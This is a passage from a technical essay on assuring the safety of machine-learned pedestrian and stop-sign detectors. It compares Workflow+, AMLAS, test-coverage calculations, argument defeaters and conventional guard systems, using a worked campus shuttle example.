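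Most published evaluations are reports from the group's own projects. Annable, Chiang and colleagues (2022) discuss an "initial evaluation" of Workflow+ in practice, and Annable, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe lessons from building software tools for it with a large carmaker. Annable, Askarpour and colleagues, in *Assurance of Complex Software-Intensive Systems using WF+*, cite feedback from their project partners that Workflow+ improves traceability. Deevy, de Moraes Machado and colleagues (2023), in *Redesigning Medical Device Assurance*, offer observations on linked cases from the ultrasound project, which was still under way.

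None of these is a controlled comparison. One could run such a comparison by giving two teams the same system and the same design change, letting only one team use Workflow+, and counting the affected claims each team missed and the hours it spent.

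## Placing data, training and verification evidence, and its limits

Paige has not published a safety argument for a learned component, judging by the titles from 2015 to 2025 in dblp's publication list, *Richard F. Paige*. The nearest McMaster work is *Comprehensive Change Impact Analysis Applied to Advanced Automotive Systems* (2024), in which Annable, Askarpour, Paige and five others used the links in Workflow+ models to trace how a design change affects a car's safety. They cite a 2022 paper by Cârlan, Gauerhof, Gallina and Burton on automating this analysis for learned components, so the group knew of the problem.

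### A Workflow+ model for the shuttle's detector

Suppose the university wants the campus shuttle to run at night and in rain as well as on dry days. The engineers would have to widen context C1 and gather much more evidence for claim G2, that the detector reports every pedestrian from at least 25 metres away. The model below is an original illustration of how Workflow+ could organise that evidence, not a McMaster example.

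Testing cannot show that the detector finds every pedestrian, so the engineers instead require it to miss fewer than one in 1,000. They count encounters rather than video frames. An encounter is one pedestrian's whole appearance in front of the shuttle, and it counts as a miss if the detector hasn't reported the person by the time they are 25 metres away.

| Claim | Records | What a program can check | What a reviewer must judge |
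|---|---|---|---|
| Q: the requirement is strict enough | Hazard analysis, stopping distances | The requirement has a link to a hazard | Whether one miss in 1,000 is tolerable |
| D: the data suit the route | Recordings, labels, labelling instructions | Every recording has labels, a date and a weather entry | Whether the labels are right and who is missing from the video |
| T: training followed the plan | Code version, settings, data version | The data version is the one reviewers approved | Whether the design choices make sense |
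| V: the trained model meets the requirement | Test results for each condition | No test recording is also in the training data | Whether the tests represent the route |
| I: the model works on the shuttle | Trials with the real camera and computer | The installed model is the one that passed the tests | Whether the trials resemble normal service |

The five claims together would support the revised G2. T gives the engineers another reason to trust the model, which they want because V depends on a sample of encounters. A detector that meets the requirement is no less safe if its developers lose the training records, but the engineers will need those records to work out what to redo after a change.

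To save labour in Workflow+, Annable and colleagues propose in *Model-Driven Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* that engineers certify an automated step, such as looking up a safety level in a table, once and then stop reviewing its outputs. This would work for the script that counts the detector's misses, but not for training. Although training is also automated, correct data do not guarantee a correct detector, so engineers have to check every trained model.

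### What retraining reopens

A year later, the engineers add video of electric scooters and retrain the detector. D reopens because someone has to check the new labels and decide whether the mix of examples is still right. The labels on the old frames remain valid. T reopens because the detector has been retrained.

V and I reopen completely, even for people on foot in dry daylight, because retraining may have changed every parameter and the new detector may be worse at something the old one did well. G2 and G1 therefore reopen too. Q can stay closed only if 25 metres is enough warning for a scooter rider, which the engineers shouldn't assume. The track tests still support G3, the claim about stopping distance, because nobody has changed the brakes.

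MITRE (2021), an American non-profit research organisation, makes a similar point about road testing. The miles a vehicle has already driven, real or simulated, may no longer indicate how safe it is once its software or decision model is updated.

Workflow+ helps less here than with ordinary software. In their slides on over-the-air updates, Annable and colleagues recommend handling data in granular chunks so that engineers can trace what a change affects. This works well before training, when a corrected label affects one frame in one data set. But training uses all the frames to set the same parameters. Engineers who correct a single label and retrain have to repeat the same tests as if they had added a thousand scooters to the data, because nobody can tell in advance which results will stay the same.

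If the engineers discover from the verification video that the detector misses scooters, and then train on that video, they need new video to verify the result. A program can compare recording numbers to detect whether the same video was used for both training and verification. A person still has to watch the route for changes, such as students starting to ride scooters, because impact analysis begins only when someone records a change.

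### What AMLAS adds

The York researchers designed AMLAS for learned components, so it is much more specific about the evidence to collect. It applies mainly to supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service. Each of its six stages has a reusable GSN argument pattern. Paterson and colleagues work through most of them for a detector of stop signs:

1. Scoping: engineers turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the detector. It must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. The probability of reporting a sign that isn't there must be below 1% per frame.
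2. Requirements: they translate these into measures that suit a model. The detector needs a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false alarms and badly placed boxes. It must keep that score across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare and other conditions.
3. Data: they show that the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete.
4. Learning: they train many candidate models, test them on internal test data, choose one and log their reasons.
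5. Verification: they test the chosen model on data that the development team has not used.
6. Deployment: they show that the model still meets its safety requirements inside the vehicle.

The shuttle's claims D, T, V and I correspond roughly to the last four stages, but AMLAS divides D into four claims, which makes gaps easier to find. In the stop-sign example, a single claim that "the data are suitable" could hide several gaps. The images come from Germany, so engineers have to remove signs that do not apply on British roads. The camera is also different, although its resolution is the same. There are too few images of heavy rain, so the engineers add synthetic ones.

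Some of the example's numbers need more support. If the 95% is an average over all frames, a detector could meet the requirement while missing one sign in twenty in every frame, because a branch that hides a sign in one frame probably hides it in the next. The shuttle's engineers therefore count encounters. Paterson and colleagues warn that a single performance threshold rarely captures safety but rely on mean average precision alone, though they require engineers to show that the chosen threshold satisfies the detector's original requirements.

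AMLAS labels each work product with a letter and uses the same letters in its argument patterns. A Workflow+ metamodel could turn those labels into links that a program can check. A worked example from the British standards body, BSI (2025), is another source of work products. It applies ISO's 2024 guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles to a learned object detector.

### Opacity

If the new detector misses a woman carrying a dark umbrella, the training record shows engineers which data, settings and code produced the detector, and may let them train it again. It doesn't show why the detector missed her. The recordings may have contained few umbrellas, or the detector may depend on the outline of a head. AMLAS's development log has the same limitation, since it records why engineers chose a particular network but not why the network responds as it does.

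Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) acknowledge this limit most directly in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They want developers of critical systems to understand almost completely how the system works. They consider this infeasible for machine learning at present because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment, using a limited set of examples, and the model's inner workings are opaque.

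Experiments can partly make up for this. The engineers could ask a volunteer to walk past the shuttle with and without an umbrella. That would test one explanation for one detector, and they would have to repeat the test after retraining.

### Coverage and the failure-rate calculation

If the detector misses a fraction $p$ of pedestrians, it has a probability of $(1-p)^n$ of passing $n$ independent tests without a miss. The engineers want this probability to be no higher than $1-C$, where $C$ is the confidence they need. Solving for $n$ gives

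$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.001$ and $C = 95\%$, they need 2,995 tests without a miss. If they planned to allow one miss, they would need about 4,740. The tests must also be representative of the encounters the shuttle will have in service.

If only 30 of the 2,995 tests took place at night in rain, the formula supports only a miss rate below about 9.5% for that condition. Suppose rainy nights account for 1% of encounters. A detector that missed 9.5% of pedestrians on those nights and none at other times would have an overall miss rate just under one in 1,000. It would meet the requirement despite being dangerous to pedestrians on rainy nights.

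The engineers can't safely fill this gap with results from dry days. In an abstract in the University of Waterloo's *MASc Seminar* (2026), Spencer Delcore describes how end-to-end driving systems, which use learning all the way from sensing to driving decisions, unpredictably become less safe in bad weather or when sensors fail.

Finer divisions quickly become impractical. Paterson and colleagues list four levels each of rain, fog and glare for the stop-sign detector, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations. Some are impossible, but running 2,995 tests for every combination would take more than five million in total.

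Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that complete coverage is unlikely for most real systems. They recommend verification data that over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Such tests are good for finding faults, but they aren't representative, so engineers can't put their total number into the formula. Engineers need either a separate calculation for each condition or a separate random sample of ordinary encounters.

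Formal verification can check some of the inputs that fall between tests. Paterson and colleagues suggest DeepCert, a tool with which engineers model fog as a mathematical change to an image. Engineers can then prove that the detector will not misclassify any image in the verification set below a certain level of fog. The proof applies only to those images and that model of fog. Such methods also don't yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses.

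Hu, Di Sandro and colleagues, in *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components*, think AMLAS does not do enough about changes in the operating environment, such as frost or dimmer light. They propose an extension, AMLAS-r, for arguing that a component's performance stays reasonably steady through such changes. The argument would presumably cover only the changes that engineers had anticipated.

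### Confidence in the evidence

The argument could be weak even if every row of the shuttle's table contained an approved record. People labelling dark, wet video may overlook the same pedestrians that the detector misses. The test program would not count these misses, because the pedestrians would be absent from the labels. More tests with the same kind of labels would not reveal the problem.

Paterson and colleagues accept that engineers may need separate arguments to justify confidence in documents such as the description of the operating environment. They leave these arguments out of their scoping diagram to keep it clear, which is reasonable, but a reviewer could easily forget to ask for them.

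*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) addresses this limit directly. Its templates, written for the British defence laboratory Dstl, cover learned sensors, changes to a system over time, confidence in evidence, and "argument defeaters", which are reasons an argument might be wrong. For the shuttle, a defeater for V would be that labellers overlooked people in the dark. The engineers could respond by asking volunteers to walk the route at night with position trackers, so the correct answer wouldn't depend on anyone seeing them in the video.

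Generative AI can help find defeaters. Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) evaluated 171 AI-generated defeaters for two industrial assurance cases, one nuclear and one automotive. The developers of those cases confirmed that 25% were reasonable doubts or real errors. Many suggestions have to be discarded, but all 171 are worth reading to find about forty useful objections.

Small doubts also accumulate. If reviewers are 95% sure of each of the shuttle's five claims, and their doubts are independent, they should be only about 77% sure that all five are true.

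### Guards around the learned component

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone is insufficient when a system needs very high confidence. Conventional critical systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about three billion tests without a failure. A shuttle that met 500 pedestrians a day would need more than 16,000 years to encounter that many. A slow campus shuttle might justify a much less demanding target, but even a limit of one failure in a million would take about three million tests. For conventional systems, engineers supplement testing with their understanding of the design, but they lack that understanding of the detector.

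Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy is to depend less on the learned component. Engineers surround it with simpler systems, called guards, that check its behaviour during operation and can intervene. Several layers of protection provide defence in depth. They call this the dependability perspective and contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, in which engineers try to assure the learned component itself through careful training, testing and restrictions. AMLAS is closer to the trustworthiness perspective, although it starts from the hazards of the whole vehicle.

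The shuttle's guard could be a laser scanner with a short, conventional program that brakes for any solid object within 12 metres, without having to recognise a pedestrian. The engineers would add a claim about the guard under G1 and could then accept a higher miss rate from the detector. But the shuttle would also brake for rubbish bags, and a sudden stop can injure standing passengers.

If the detector and the guard each missed one pedestrian in 1,000 independently, both would miss the same person once in a million encounters. But heavy rain can interfere with both cameras and laser scanners, so their failures may not be independent. If the guard failed in a tenth of the cases where the detector failed, the combined rate would be one in 10,000, which is 100 times higher.

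Bloomfield and Rushby admit that guards for a self-driving car are difficult to build without machine learning to perceive other vehicles. They suggest reducing the trust placed in such guards by using diverse designs, dividing the operational domain into very small parts, and adding further layers that end in conventionally engineered guards. They conclude that both perspectives are necessary.

Faron (2026), a McMaster student, designed a guard of this kind in the thesis *Safety Enhancement of AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicle Architectures via Assurance Case Design Analysis*. Faron started from a car architecture for the EcoCAR EV Challenge, a university competition. The car used learned perception without the protection a safety-critical system would need, because such protection was outside the competition's scope. McMaster's catalogue entry for the thesis does not mention Paige.

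Faron wrote an assurance case for the original design and used it to identify likely points of failure and improve the design. The redesign adds a second perception layer that contains only deterministic algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. This layer compares its results with those of the learned layer and overrides the driving commands if the two disagree. A second assurance case sets out the assumptions and evidence needed to show that the new design is safe. Both layers use the same sensor data, so neither would detect a pedestrian whom the sensors miss.
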